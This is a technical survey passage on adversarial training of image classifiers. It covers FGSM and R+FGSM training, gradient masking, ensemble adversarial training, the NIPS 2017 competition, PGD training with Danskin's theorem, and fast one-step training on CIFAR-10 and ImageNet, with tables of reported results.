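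Vivek and Babu (2020), in *Regularizers for Single-step Adversarial Training*, tracked this process in a WideResNet-28-10 trained with FGSM on CIFAR-10. After 4,000 updates, FGSM and PGD raised the loss by similar amounts at ε = 8/255. After about 8,000 updates, the network's outputs for FGSM and multi-step perturbations began to diverge, and after 60,000, PGD reached a much higher loss than FGSM. Neither change occurred in a network trained with PGD. The one-step attack is thus useful at first but can become ineffective during training, sometimes abruptly, as researchers later found.

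### A random step before the gradient step

If the gradient misleads only very close to the image, an attacker can move away from the image before computing it. The attack that Tramèr and colleagues built on this idea is R+FGSM:

x′ = x + α·sign(r), with r drawn from a normal distribution for each pixel value,

x″ = x′ + (ε − α)·sign(∇ₓ′L(θ, x′, y)), with α < ε.

The first line moves every pixel value up or down by α at random. The second takes an FGSM step of size ε − α from there, so no value moves by more than ε in total. The attack still needs only one gradient. It seems weaker than FGSM at first, because it uses part of the allowed change on random noise.

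In the one-pixel example with α = 4, the degenerate curve slopes back towards zero from +4, so the attack ends at the clean image. From −4, the attack continues to −8, where the loss is 2.30, so it succeeds half the time. A two-step attack with steps of 4 and no random start never succeeds, because it moves from 0 to +4 and back to 0.

Something similar happened on ImageNet. The table gives error rates for the least-likely-class version of each attack, with ε = 16/256 and α = ε/2:

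| Network | One step | Random step, then one step | Two gradient steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inception v3, ordinary | 69.6% | 80.0% | 86.3% |
| Inception v3, one-step training | 26.6% | 64.8% | 58.3% |
| Inception ResNet v2, ordinary | 50.7% | 56.3% | 69.9% |
| Inception ResNet v2, one-step training | 21.4% | 37.5% | 41.6% |

The random step makes the attack stronger on every network, including the ordinary ones, whose loss also seems somewhat uneven near the image. The trained Inception v3 stands out because its error rate more than doubles and a random first step works better than a first step along its gradient. On the trained Inception ResNet v2, two gradient steps still work better, so masking was less severe there.

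On MNIST, the effect depended on the architecture. One convolutional network trained with FGSM at ε = 0.3 had an error rate of 4.3% under FGSM and 40.6% under R+FGSM. With input dropout, which deletes random pixels during training, the same architecture's error rates were 11.6% and 11.1%, with no sign of masking. Tramèr and colleagues thought the deletions made the training perturbations more varied. But input dropout did little for the other architectures, and other researchers had already found that it considerably reduces accuracy on ImageNet.

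Training on R+FGSM did not solve the problem when it was tried on MNIST. The trained network classified more than 90% of images correctly under R+FGSM but only 18.0% under 20-step PGD. R+FGSM is also a poor choice for an attacker without access to the target model, because the random step makes perturbations transfer less well. Perturbations computed on Inception v4 gave the adversarially trained Inception v3 an error rate of 31.4% with the random step and 36.3% without it.

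### Ensemble adversarial training

The degenerate solution is possible because the same weights determine both the network's answers and the perturbations it trains on. Tramèr and colleagues reduced this dependence by taking some of the perturbations from other networks, already trained and with fixed weights. Those perturbations stay the same as the new network changes. If an outside network lowers the pixel in the one-pixel example by 8, the loss of 2.30 enters the training loss, and the new network can reduce it only by classifying that perturbed image correctly.

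They trained three networks in this way:

| Network in training | Fixed networks that supply perturbations |
|---|---|
| Inception v3, first version | Inception v3, ResNet v2-50 |
| Inception v3, second version | Inception v3, ResNet v2-50, Inception ResNet v2 |
| Inception ResNet v2 | Inception v3, Inception ResNet v2 |

For each minibatch, the program picks one source at random from the fixed networks and the network in training. It computes one-step least-likely-class perturbations on that source and replaces half of the 16 images with their perturbed versions. The network in training is therefore the source for about a third of the minibatches when there are two fixed networks, and about a quarter when there are three.

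The method can take less computation per minibatch than ordinary one-step training because it can reuse stored gradients from the fixed networks. Tramèr and colleagues instead kept all the networks in memory, so they halved the minibatch from the 32 images used in 2016 to 16. Training also took longer to converge, with 280 passes through the data for Inception v3 compared with 187 in 2016.

To test transfer, they computed perturbations on three networks that had played no part in training: Inception v4, ResNet v1-50 and ResNet v2-101. They used five attacks on each of the three and on all three combined, 20 attacks in total. The last column gives the error rate under the worst of the 20:

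| Network | Clean | White-box, one step | Worst transfer attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inception v3, ordinary | 22.0% | 69.6% | 51.2% |
| Inception v3, one-step training | 22.0% | 26.6% | 40.8% |
| Inception v3, two fixed networks | 23.6% | 30.0% | 34.0% |
| Inception v3, three fixed networks | 24.2% | 43.3% | 33.4% |
| Inception ResNet v2, ordinary | 19.6% | 50.7% | 44.4% |
| Inception ResNet v2, one-step training | 19.8% | 21.4% | 34.5% |
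| Inception ResNet v2, two fixed networks | 20.2% | 26.0% | 27.0% |

The best network (last row) has an error rate under transfer only 6.8 points above its clean error rate. Adding a third fixed network barely helped Inception v3 against transfer, since the drop from 34.0% to 33.4% could be chance, and made it much weaker against the white-box attack. Tramèr and colleagues concluded that the benefit comes mainly from separating the attack from the network during training, and much less from variety among the perturbations.

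FGSM was the most damaging of the transferred attacks. Multi-step perturbations transferred poorly, as the 2016 argument had assumed, but the argument was wrong to rely on the network's resistance to one-step perturbations.

On MNIST, the method lowered the worst transfer error in most cases, for example from 29.3% to 14.5% for one architecture with three fixed networks. For a fully connected network, the error rose from 32.5% to 38.6% with one fixed network and fell only slightly, to 29.8%, with three.

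Masking also decreased. The one-step attack reached 13% and 18% of the estimated maximum loss on the two new versions of Inception v3, up from 7% on the 2016 network. Two gradient steps again worked better than a random step followed by one gradient step. In another test, Tramèr and colleagues searched near each of 500 images for up to 100 mutually perpendicular perturbations that all caused errors. For the 2016 network at ε of 10 or more, they found none near about 80% of the images, but at least 90 near most of the others. With ensemble adversarial training, only a small fraction of images had many such perturbations. The search follows the gradient, so masking alone may explain why it found none near so many images for the 2016 network.

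### What the theorem covers

Tramèr and colleagues also gave a theorem on attackers the network has not met in training. It comes from the theory of domain adaptation, which studies models trained on data from some sources and used on data from another. Here each source is a fixed network's perturbations, and the new data come from the future attacker. With probability at least 1 − η, the average loss under the future attacker differs from the average loss on the N training examples by at most

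D + 2R + O(√(ln(1/η)/N)).

The discrepancy D measures how different the future attack is from the training attacks. Any two networks of the chosen type give the same answer at some rate under a training attack and at some rate under the future attack. D is the largest difference between these two rates across all such pairs, averaged over the training attacks. R measures how flexible this type of network is, roughly how well it can fit random labels, and shrinks as N grows.

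The bound is useful only if D is small, and an attacker can make D larger by inventing an attack that is stronger or behaves differently. R may also be large for networks as flexible as Inception, and the paper gives no numerical value of the bound for ImageNet. The formal version omits clean images and perturbations generated from the network being trained, although Tramèr and colleagues expect it to extend to them. They acknowledge that stronger guarantees seem unattainable for ImageNet and rely on experiments.

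### The 2017 competition

A contest at NIPS 2017, a machine-learning conference, tested the method against attacks by other people. Google Brain organised the contest and ran every submitted attack against every submitted defence. The budget for each batch of 100 images was 4, 8, 12 or 16 on the 0–255 scale. A defence's score was its average accuracy over all attacks. The final followed three development rounds.

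The Inception ResNet v2 from ensemble adversarial training ranked first among 70 defences in the first round. It scored 95.3%, compared with 89.9% for the runner-up. The organisers had chosen easy images, on which the network had 97.9% clean accuracy, so the attacks lowered its accuracy by less than three points.

Tramèr and colleagues then published the network, which gave every contestant its weights. Kurakin and colleagues report that in the final round it scored 77.3%, placing 56th of 107, and that its accuracy under the most damaging attack was 1.9%. The release may have contributed to the drop, since the team that won both attack tracks computed its perturbations on a set of networks that included all three ensemble-trained ones. But the final also used different images, and the attacks had improved from round to round.

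Many of the best defences in the final were built on the published network. The winning team, which also scored 95.3%, put a denoising network in front of each of four classifiers and averaged their outputs. Two of the four came from ensemble adversarial training, according to *Defense against Adversarial Attacks Using High-Level Representation Guided Denoiser* (2017). The winning defence's accuracy still fell to 11.8% under one attack, an almost complete failure that an average over many mostly weak attacks can hide. The highest worst-case accuracy was 53.6%, from a team that ranked 24th overall and randomly altered each image before passing it to the published Inception ResNet v2.

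### White-box attacks and stronger transfer attacks

Ensemble adversarial training did not protect against an attacker who has the network's weights. Tramèr and colleagues reported that the multi-step least-likely-class attack and the random-step attack caused about as many errors on a network trained this way as on the 2016 network. *Countering Adversarial Images using Input Transformations* (2017) reports an accuracy of 1.84% for such a network in a gray-box test with DeepFool, a multi-step attack that looks for a small change to the image that crosses the decision boundary.

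An attacker who can only query the network may also be able to fool it. If the network returns probabilities, the attacker can change pixels slightly, estimate the gradient from the changes in the output, and then use R+FGSM. Tramèr and colleagues mentioned this possibility but did not test it.

The protection against transfer held up better at first, then eroded as attacks improved. The team behind the winning attacks, Dong, Liao and colleagues (2017), in *Boosting Adversarial Attacks with Momentum*, argued that ordinary multi-step attacks transfer poorly because they settle on perturbations that suit one network only. Their attack keeps a running sum g of all gradients so far, each scaled to the same size:

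g ← μ·g + ∇ₓL / ‖∇ₓL‖₁.

Each step then moves the pixels by a fixed amount in the direction sign(g). With μ = 1, the value they used, old gradients count as much as new ones and the direction changes little from step to step. They also attacked several networks at once by averaging the networks' logits, the scores before conversion to probabilities.

Eight years later, Guo, Wan and colleagues (2025), in *Boosting Adversarial Transferability Against Defenses via Multi-Scale Transformation*, added another kind of averaging. At each step their attack computes the gradient on seven versions of the image, some blurred and reduced in resolution, and uses the mean. This can be combined with older methods that average over rescaled copies. The table gives the share of images on which each attack fooled the three ensemble-trained networks, all at ε = 16:

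| Attack | Perturbations computed on | Inception v3, two fixed networks | Inception v3, three fixed networks | Inception ResNet v2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Multi-step | Inception v3 | 7.5% | 6.4% | 4.1% |
| Multi-step with momentum | Inception v3 | 15.1% | 15.2% | 7.8% |
| Multi-step with momentum | Six other networks | 37.6% | 40.3% | 23.3% |
| Guo and colleagues, combined with rescaled copies | Inception v3 | 62.2% | 64.2% | 45.7% |

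The first three rows are from Dong and colleagues. The six networks in the third row always include the two other ensemble-trained ones, so that attacker had a good model of the defence. The attack in the last row needed only an ordinary Inception v3. Guo and colleagues used a different set of 1,000 images, so small differences between the rows are unreliable, but the rise from 15.1% to 62.2% is far too large for that to explain. These attackers were "much stronger", in the theorem's terms, than the ones in training.

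The three networks are still common targets for new transfer attacks. *Anchoring Adversarial Trajectories to Data Manifolds* (2026) lists them as "robust ensembles", although each is a single network and none is robust to a white-box multi-step attack.

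## 2017–2018: training against multi-step attacks

One-step training left networks vulnerable to attacks that take several gradient steps, so in 2017 Mądry and colleagues put a multi-step attack, projected gradient descent (PGD), inside the training loop and updated the weights only on the perturbed images. Under 20-step PGD at ε = 8, their best CIFAR-10 network classified 45.8% of test images correctly, while the same architecture trained with FGSM scored 0.0%. They justified the method with experiments on how reliably PGD finds a high loss and with a theorem about maxima, whose conditions real networks do not fully meet.

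### Minimising a maximum

The training objective is

min over θ of ρ(θ), where ρ(θ) = the average over images of [max L(θ, x + δ, y) over all δ with ‖δ‖∞ ≤ ε].

Finding the inner maximum, the worst-case loss on one image, means attacking the network, and the outer minimisation is the training. Problems of this form go back to the statistician Abraham Wald's work in the 1930s and 1940s. Shaham et al. and Huang et al. had applied the idea to neural networks in 2015, but they trained with only one gradient step per image.

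In the tutorial chapter *From adversarial examples to training robust models*, the maximum sits inside the minimum because the attacker moves second and can tailor the perturbation to the known weights. Mądry, Belyaeva and colleagues (2018) point out in *Adversarial Examples and Misclassification Attacks* that replacing the maximum with an average over random perturbations would give ordinary data augmentation.

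The budget includes δ = 0, so the worst-case loss on an image is never lower than its clean loss. A network with a low ρ therefore has a low loss on clean images, so the objective needs no separate clean term like the one in the mixed objective of 2014.

Training on FGSM images alone solves a simplified version of this problem, in which the loss is a straight line within the budget. The simplification works when ε is small enough for the loss to be nearly linear. For larger budgets, Mądry and colleagues replaced the single step with PGD:

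xᵗ⁺¹ = Π(xᵗ + α·sign(∇ₓL(θ, xᵗ, y))).

Here xᵗ is the image after t steps, α is the step size, and Π moves any pixel value outside the budget back to the budget's edge. The paper prints the gradient at x instead of xᵗ, evidently by mistake, since every step would then point in the same direction. The name is also slightly wrong, because the attack increases the loss and so is a form of gradient ascent, as Cevher (2023) points out in *Adversarial machine learning and generative adversarial networks*.

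### The PGD training loop

For CIFAR-10, Mądry and colleagues used K = 7 steps of size α = 2 and a budget of ε = 8, all on the 0–255 scale. One update goes as follows:

1. Draw a minibatch of labelled images.
2. Add a random amount between −8 and 8 to every pixel value.
3. Compute the gradient of the loss with respect to the pixels of the changed image, using the correct label.
4. Move every pixel value by 2 in the direction that raises the loss.
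5. Bring back any value that is now more than 8 away from the original.
6. Repeat steps 3 to 5 until the attack has taken seven steps.
7. Compute the gradient of the loss with respect to the weights on the perturbed minibatch alone, update the weights and discard the perturbed images.

Seven steps can move a pixel value by 14, almost the full width of the allowed range. On MNIST, with ε = 0.3, the attack used 40 steps of 0.01, which can move a value by 0.4 within a range 0.6 wide.

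The one-pixel example from the previous section shows why PGD starts at a random point. The degenerate network's worst perturbation is −8, where the loss is 2.30, but FGSM goes to +8, where the loss is 0.10. PGD started from the clean image also fails, because it only moves back and forth between 0 and +2 in steps of 2. From a random start at −3, it moves to −5, −7 and −8, and the loss rises from 0.80 to 1.40, 2.00 and 2.30. Every start below −1 ends at −8, so one run finds the worst perturbation with probability 7/16 (about 44%).

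Mądry and colleagues ran PGD only once per image in each epoch, because the next epoch would use a new random start. If the degenerate network never changed, PGD would have a 94% chance of finding −8 at least once in five epochs. *From adversarial examples to training robust models* recommends random starts for a similar reason. Without them, a network can learn a loss that is nearly flat at the training images but steep very close to them.

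Each attack step takes a forward and a backward pass. With K = 7, an update takes eight forward and eight backward passes, compared with one of each in ordinary training and two of each for the mixed FGSM objective. The attack does not need weight gradients, so skipping them saves some time. If a forward pass, a backward pass without weight gradients, and the weight gradients each take one unit, ordinary training needs 3 units and PGD training needs 7 × 2 + 3 = 17, or 5.7 times as many. The tutorial's code loses this saving because it computes the weight gradients at every attack step and then discards them.

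Perturbing only half of each minibatch, as Kurakin and colleagues did in 2016, would reduce the count from eight passes of each kind to 4.5. According to the tutorial, practitioners also commonly include some clean loss, though they do so because it tends to improve clean accuracy slightly.

### Danskin's theorem

Step 7 treats the perturbed image as fixed, although a change in the weights also changes which perturbation is worst. Danskin's theorem, a result from the 1960s, gives conditions under which this is correct. If exactly one perturbation δ* reaches the maximum, then

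∇θ [max L(θ, x + δ, y)] = ∇θ L(θ, x + δ*, y).

The ordinary weight gradient, computed at the worst perturbation, is also the gradient of the worst-case loss. Huang and colleagues proved a closely related result in 2015.

The three-pixel classifier from the earlier sections allows a direct check of the theorem, because its worst-case loss has an exact formula, ζ(ε‖w‖₁ − w·x) for label 1 and b = 0. The gradient of this loss with respect to w is −0.4195 × (0.35, 0.45, 0.15), which equals the ordinary gradient on the FGSM-perturbed image, as stated in the theorem.

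The theorem requires the set of allowed perturbations to be closed and bounded, which is true for an L∞ budget. The loss must also be differentiable in the weights everywhere, with a gradient that is continuous in both the weights and the perturbation. Some textbook versions require the loss to be convex in the weights, which is false for deep networks, but Cevher also gives a general version without that condition.

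ReLU networks violate the assumption about gradients. A ReLU outputs its input if positive and zero otherwise, so it has a kink at zero, where the derivative jumps. Max-pooling, which keeps the largest of several neighbouring values, also has kinks. Mądry and colleagues argue that these points are a negligible part of the space and that training will never land on one. *Optimization and Optimizers for Adversarial Robustness* (2023) instead uses a more general form of the theorem, with a kind of derivative that is also defined at kinks.

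Inexact maximisation is a bigger problem. PGD usually ends at a local maximum, where the loss is higher than at nearby points but not necessarily the highest within the budget. Mądry and colleagues respond by considering a smaller region in which the loss is highest at that point. Applied to this region, the theorem suggests that the update makes the network more resistant to the adversarial example PGD found. The loss could still rise elsewhere in the budget.

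*Adversarial Robustness Against the Union of Multiple Perturbation Models* (2019) describes adversarial training as a heuristic that has generally worked well. In an example from *Optimization and Optimizers for Adversarial Robustness*, training on a suboptimal point gives a weight gradient of zero, so training cannot proceed. In practice, though, the tutorial reports that the better the inner attack, the more closely training seems to behave as the theorem predicts.

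### When several perturbations tie

Mądry and colleagues also stated as a corollary that the negative weight gradient at any adversarial example that maximises the loss, if nonzero, is a direction that lowers the worst-case loss. *Finding Actual Descent Directions for Adversarial Training* (Latorre, Krawczuk and colleagues, 2023) gave a counterexample showing that a step against the gradient at such an example can raise the worst-case loss, however small the learning rate.

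The trouble arises when several perturbations tie for the highest loss. Suppose a network has two weights and two tied perturbations, with weight gradients (1, 2) and (1, −2). A small step of −t × (1, 2) lowers the loss at the first perturbation by about 5t but raises it at the second by about 3t, so the worst-case loss goes up. A step of −t × (1, 0) would lower both losses by about t. To lower the worst-case loss, an update has to take account of every tied perturbation, but PGD supplies only one.

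The proof of the corollary shows that the worst-case loss rises when the weights move along the gradient, and concludes that it must fall when they move the opposite way. But when several perturbations give the same maximum loss, it can rise in both directions. Cevher illustrates this with the maximum of θδ over δ between −1 and 1, which equals |θ|. At θ = 0, every δ is a maximiser. Choosing δ = 1 gives a gradient of 1, but moving θ the opposite way, below 0, also increases |θ|.

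Exact ties may be rare in a real network, but near ties can cause the same problem, because an update of ordinary size can push another perturbation's loss above that of the perturbation PGD found. *Extreme Miscalibration and the Illusion of Adversarial Robustness* (2024) likewise states that making a model less sensitive to one adversarial example does not guarantee less sensitivity to the others.

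In *Finding Actual Descent Directions For Adversarial Training*, Latorre and colleagues therefore proposed DDi (Danskin's Descent Direction), which uses several maximisers to choose each weight update. On CIFAR-10, they found that DDi improved robustness faster than PGD early in training for networks with smooth activations and no batch normalisation. PGD still did better with the more common combination of ReLU and batch normalisation, and they write that current theory can't explain why. Cevher, a co-author, concludes that the missing guarantee does not seem to matter in practice.

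Adversarial training can also fail to converge. In *Nash Equilibria and Pitfalls of Adversarial Training in Adversarial Robustness Games*, Balcan, Pukdee and colleagues (2023) modelled the attacker and the classifier as players who take turns, each making the best response to the other's last move. They proved that these responses may never converge, even for a linear classifier, although the game has a single equilibrium at which the classifier is provably robust. The proof does not directly apply to real training, which updates the weights in small steps instead of finding a complete best response each turn.

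The main evidence that the outer problem is solvable is that the loss on PGD-perturbed training images fell steadily on both datasets in Mądry and colleagues' experiments. A falling PGD loss means a falling worst-case loss only if PGD comes close to the true maximum throughout training.

### 100,000 restarts

Mądry and colleagues tested how close PGD comes to finding the maximum loss, using five test images each from MNIST and CIFAR-10. They ran PGD from 100,000 random starting points around each image until the loss stopped rising, on both ordinary and adversarially trained networks. The final losses for each image and network clustered tightly, with no outliers, and were much lower on the adversarially trained networks.

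The runs reached multiple maxima, which were about as far apart as random points within the budget, and the directions to them from the original image were nearly perpendicular. On the straight line between two maxima, the loss dipped in the middle but stayed well above its value at a random point. Some harmful perturbations pointed partly against the gradient at the clean image, so FGSM would never find them.

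PGD therefore seems to reach a similar loss almost regardless of where it starts, so one random start usually gives a fair estimate of the loss that many starts would find. But the same result weakens the theoretical argument for the weight update, because relying on a single maximiser is unreliable when many separate maxima have nearly the same loss.

Even 100,000 restarts would probably miss a maximum that PGD can reach only from a very small region around it. If one start in a million led there, 100,000 restarts would miss it about 90% of the time. Mądry and colleagues acknowledge that much higher, isolated maxima may exist, and claim only that gradient methods have difficulty finding them. Their largest experiment also covered only ten images.

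### FGSM training, PGD training and network size

On CIFAR-10, Mądry and colleagues trained a ResNet and a version with layers ten times as wide. The table gives accuracy on all 10,000 test images, with white-box attacks at ε = 8:

| Network | Training | Clean | FGSM | Random step, then FGSM | PGD, 7 steps | PGD, 20 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simple | Ordinary | 92.7% | 27.5% | 19.6% | 1.2% | 0.8% |
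| Simple | FGSM | 87.4% | 90.9% | 90.4% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Simple | PGD | 79.4% | 51.7% | 55.9% | 47.1% | 43.7% |
| Wide | Ordinary | 95.2% | 32.7% | 25.1% | 4.1% | 3.5% |
| Wide | FGSM | 90.3% | 95.1% | 95.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Wide | PGD | 87.3% | 56.1% | 60.3% | 50.0% | 45.8% |

The FGSM-trained networks have the highest accuracy under both one-step attacks but fail completely under PGD. Their accuracy is higher under FGSM than on clean images, which Mądry and colleagues attribute to label leaking. On ImageNet, Tramèr and colleagues had exposed hidden gradients by adding a random step before FGSM, but here that test does not reveal the networks' weakness to PGD.

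The wide FGSM-trained network also failed against attackers who did not have its weights. Its accuracy was again 0.0% under PGD perturbations computed on an independently initialised copy, and 56.5% under those computed on an ordinary wide network.

PGD training lowers clean accuracy by 13.3 percentage points on the simple network but by only 7.9 on the wide one. Extra width raises accuracy under 20-step PGD by 2.1 points, much less than it raises clean accuracy. Mądry and colleagues explain the need for larger networks geometrically. A robust classifier has to separate boxes around the points that represent images, not just the points themselves, and this can require a more complicated boundary.

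"Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks" tested the effect of network size on MNIST, starting with a convolutional network with 2 and 4 filters in its two convolutional layers and repeatedly doubling its size. Small networks trained with PGD gave the same answer for every image, although ordinary training could make them accurate. As the networks grew, the loss on PGD examples fell. Extra size also gave ordinarily trained networks some resistance to one-step attacks.

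These results only partly support Kurakin and colleagues' suggestion that multi-step training had failed on ImageNet because the networks were too small, since even the simple ResNet scored 43.7% under 20-step PGD. The two experiments also differed in dataset, budget and mix of images, so comparing them does not establish why the earlier training failed.

### Results on MNIST and CIFAR-10

In 2017, models trained by Mądry and colleagues kept over 89% accuracy on MNIST and 46% on CIFAR-10 under the strongest attacks they tried. For CIFAR-10, that attack was PGD with 20 steps at ε = 8. An attack that used a different loss, from Carlini and Wagner, left accuracy slightly higher, at 46.8%. Later attacks have lowered both the 89% and 46% figures.

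The MNIST evaluation at ε = 0.3 varied the number of attack steps and the number of random starts. An attack with 20 restarts succeeds on an image if any of its 20 runs succeeds.

| White-box attack on the MNIST network | 1 start | 20 starts |
|---|---|---|
| PGD, 40 steps | 93.2% | 90.4% |
| PGD, 100 steps | 91.8% | 89.3% |

The network's clean accuracy was 98.8%. Extra starts caused errors on about 280 more images at 40 steps and 250 more at 100 steps. Even if the final losses cluster tightly, one start may cross the decision boundary where another narrowly fails to, so testing with a single start overstates robust accuracy.

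Accuracy under transfer attacks was at least 95.4% on MNIST and 64.2% on CIFAR-10. The CIFAR-10 figure is for 7-step PGD computed on an independently trained copy of the network. The same attack computed on the network itself reduced accuracy to 50.0%, so this comparison shows no sign of gradient masking, unlike the ImageNet results for one-step training.

The much better score on MNIST probably has a lot to do with the images, in which most pixels are nearly black or nearly white. A change of 0.3 can raise a black pixel from 0 to 0.3 or lower a white one from 1 to 0.7, and a threshold at 0.5 would still separate them. Mądry and colleagues found that their network had learned to apply thresholds like this. Only 3 of the 32 filters in its first layer were in use, each with a single nonzero weight, so the layer passed on three thresholded copies of the image. Consistent with this, accuracy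 fell sharply at budgets just above 0.3.

When the same features were built into a network by hand, without adversarial training, PGD fooled it on every test image. Thresholds also make the trained network harder to test. A ReLU that outputs zero passes back no gradient, so it gives a gradient attack no information about the pixels it has blocked.

### Security against first-order attackers

A first-order attack uses only the gradient of the loss with respect to the image. Mądry and colleagues proposed that a network robust to PGD would also be robust to every other first-order attack, and called PGD a "universal" first-order adversary. They observed that many restarts of PGD reached similar losses, and that networks trained with PGD also resisted the other attacks they tried. They only conjectured that no first-order attack would find significantly higher maxima than PGD.

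They compared this to cryptography, where a system counts as secure if no attacker with a realistic amount of computing time can break it. Gradient methods have a similar status in their argument because nearly all large-scale training of neural networks relies on them. The comparison is loose, because cryptographers limit their attackers' computation and usually base a proof of security on a problem that many people have failed to solve efficiently. Here, the supposedly hard problem is finding better perturbations for one particular network, and the evidence for its difficulty was a few months old.

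A single first-order attack that reliably finds much higher losses than PGD within the same budget would refute the conjecture. An attack that causes more errors without finding higher losses would undermine the conjecture's use as a security guarantee, even though it would not contradict the wording.

That second possibility is realistic because cross-entropy only approximates classification error. Cevher gives an example with four classes, where the correct answer is dog. If the network gives dog a probability of 0.49 and cat 0.51, it is wrong, with a loss of 0.71. If it gives dog 0.26 and the other classes 0.24, 0.25 and 0.25, it is right, with a loss of 1.35. An attacker who maximises cross-entropy would therefore choose the second perturbation, even though the network still classifies the image correctly.

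Partly on this basis, Robey, Latorre and colleagues (2023) argue in *Adversarial Training Should Be Cast as a Non-Zero-Sum Game* that the attacker and the trainer should have different objectives. For each wrong class, their attack, BETA, uses gradients to find a perturbation that raises that class's score as far as possible above the correct class's score. It then keeps the most successful perturbation. The trainer still minimises cross-entropy.

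Cevher reports results for a CIFAR-10 network trained with 10-step PGD, measured at its best point during training. Its accuracy was 45.91% under 40-step PGD and 43.64% under 10-step BETA. BETA attacks nine wrong classes, so it takes about 90 gradient steps per image compared with PGD's 40, and the extra computation may explain some of the difference. Still, BETA uses only gradients and caused errors that a fairly long PGD run had missed. The 2.3-point gap is a modest correction to PGD's estimate, much smaller than the drop in accuracy of FGSM-trained networks under PGD.

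By the end of training, the same network's accuracy under 40-step PGD had fallen from 45.91% to 39.45%. Continuing to train against PGD can therefore reduce robustness on new images. With BETA as the training attack, the corresponding accuracy fell only from 45.22% to 45.00%.

Mądry and colleagues expected an even stronger guarantee against attackers without access to the network, who have less information. That need not hold for a given attack, as the transfer results for one-step training on ImageNet had shown.

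*From adversarial examples to training robust models* carefully checks the robustness of a small MNIST network at ε = 0.1. Training with 20-step PGD reduced the error under that attack from 71% to 2.8%. The error was 2.6% under FGSM and stayed between 2.8% and 2.9% under PGD with twice as many steps, with a random start and with another step size. The tutorial describes this step size as smaller, but its code uses one five times as large. It still recommends trying other optimisers and multiple restarts, and warns that someone may later invent a better attack within the same budget. Mądry and colleagues opened their own claim to this risk by publishing their code and inviting others to attack the MNIST and CIFAR-10 networks.

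## 2019–2026: fast one-step training and its sudden collapse

PGD training with seven attack steps takes eight times as many passes through the network per update as ordinary training. In 2019 and 2020, researchers reduced the computation to near that of ordinary training, first by using each backward pass twice and then by returning to FGSM with a random starting point. But partway through a run, a network trained with one-step attacks can lose all its robustness to multi-step attacks within one epoch. Researchers have proposed several explanations and many remedies. With the best remedies, one-step training now matches PGD training on small images at the usual perturbation budget of 8/255, but whether it does so at larger budgets is still unclear.

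### Using each backward pass twice

PGD training computes pixel gradients for the attack and then, in a separate pass, weight gradients for the update. A single backward pass can produce both, and Ali Shafahi and colleagues built "free" adversarial training on this fact in 2019. Wong, Rice and Kolter (2020), in *Fast is better than free*, describe the procedure as follows:

1. Draw a minibatch and keep the perturbation δ left over from the previous one.
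2. Compute the loss on x + δ and backpropagate once, which gives gradients for both the weights and the pixels.
3. Move every value of δ by ε in the direction that raises the loss, and clip it to the budget.
4. Update the weights with the gradient from step 2.
5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 until the minibatch has had m updates, then draw the next one.

The weight gradient in step 4 is computed with the perturbation before its latest change, so each weight update uses an attack that is one step old. In the first of the m updates, that perturbation comes from the previous minibatch and is unrelated to the current images.

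Free training makes only 1/m as many passes through the data, which keeps the total work at the level of ordinary training. On ImageNet, 92 nominal epochs with m = 4 meant 23 passes through the images. On CIFAR-10, Wong and colleagues ran the public code on their own hardware and measured 674 minutes for free training with m = 8, compared with 4,966 minutes for the seven-step PGD training of Mądry and colleagues.

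### FGSM from a random starting point

Free training resisted PGD attacks and FGSM training did not, although both take steps of size ε. Wong and colleagues suspected that the leftover perturbation helped simply because the attack no longer started at the clean image. They replaced it with random noise and otherwise used FGSM:

δ = a random number between −ε and ε for each pixel value,

δ ← δ + α·sign(∇ₓL(θ, x + δ, y)), clipped to between −ε and ε.

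The program then updates the weights on x + δ and moves on to the next minibatch. The best step size was α = 1.25ε, or 10/255 for a budget of 8/255. If the gradient pushes a pixel value upwards, this step raises the pixel's perturbation to the limit of 8/255 in 62.5% of cases and to between 2/255 and 8/255 in the rest. A step of 16/255 always raises it to the limit.

The one-pixel example of a degenerate network shows how a random start can help when the gradient at the clean image leads FGSM to miss the harmful perturbations. Plain FGSM always ends at +8, where the loss is 0.10, below the clean loss of 0.30. With a random start and a step of 10, the attack ends there only if it starts between −1 and +1. The other seven times out of eight, it ends at a loss of at least 0.50. A step of 16 would do even better here, so the example can't explain why real networks collapsed with that step.

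These are the results on CIFAR-10 at ε = 8/255, averaged over three runs. The attack was PGD with 50 steps and 10 restarts, and all the networks used the same architecture and fast training techniques.

| Training attack | Step size | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under PGD | Minutes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM from the clean image | 8/255 | 85.18% | 0.00% | 12.4 |
| FGSM from the previous minibatch's perturbation | 8/255 | 86.02% | 42.37% | 12.2 |
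| FGSM from a random point | 8/255 | 85.32% | 44.01% | 12.3 |
| FGSM from a random point | 10/255 | 83.81% | 46.06% | 12.2 |
| FGSM from a random point | 16/255 | 86.05% | 0.00% | 12.1 |
| Free, m = 8 | 8/255 | 78.38% | 46.18% | 20.9 |
| PGD, 7 steps | – | 82.46% | 50.69% | 68.8 |

Wong and colleagues concluded that FGSM with a random start is as effective as PGD training. Their FGSM method matches the 45.8% that Mądry and colleagues reported in 2017, but the PGD network in the last row scores 4.6 points higher under the same attack. Part of that lead may come from longer training, since the PGD run had 40 epochs and the FGSM runs had 30.

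In 2017, Tramèr and colleagues tried training with a random step of exactly ε/2 followed by a gradient step of the same size, without success. Wong and colleagues repeated this ten times on MNIST at ε = 0.3 and got an average robust accuracy of 34.6% with a standard deviation of 36 points, so the outcome depended almost entirely on the random seed. A uniform random start raised the average to 72.9%. Adding a full gradient step raised it to 86.2% and reduced the standard deviation to 0.75 points.

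MNIST networks can also be small enough to verify exactly. Wong and colleagues checked two networks trained at ε = 0.3 against all perturbations of up to 0.1. The FGSM-trained network was provably robust on 96.8% of test images and the PGD-trained network on 96.7%, so one-step training did produce real robustness at that smaller budget.

### Where the six minutes came from

Wong and colleagues' main result was a CIFAR-10 network with 45% robust accuracy at 8/255 after six minutes of training on one graphics card. Much of the time saved came from two techniques they took from DAWNBench, a competition in fast training, rather than from FGSM. One is a cyclic learning rate, which rises from zero to a maximum and falls back to zero, and which cuts training from hundreds of epochs to tens. The other is mixed-precision arithmetic, which stores many numbers in 16 bits instead of 32.

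| Training to 45% robust accuracy | Epochs | Seconds per epoch | Total minutes |
|---|---|---|---|
| PGD, 7 steps | 10 | 104.9 | 17.5 |
| Free, m = 8 | 80 | 13.1 | 17.4 |
| FGSM with a random start | 15 | 25.4 | 6.3 |

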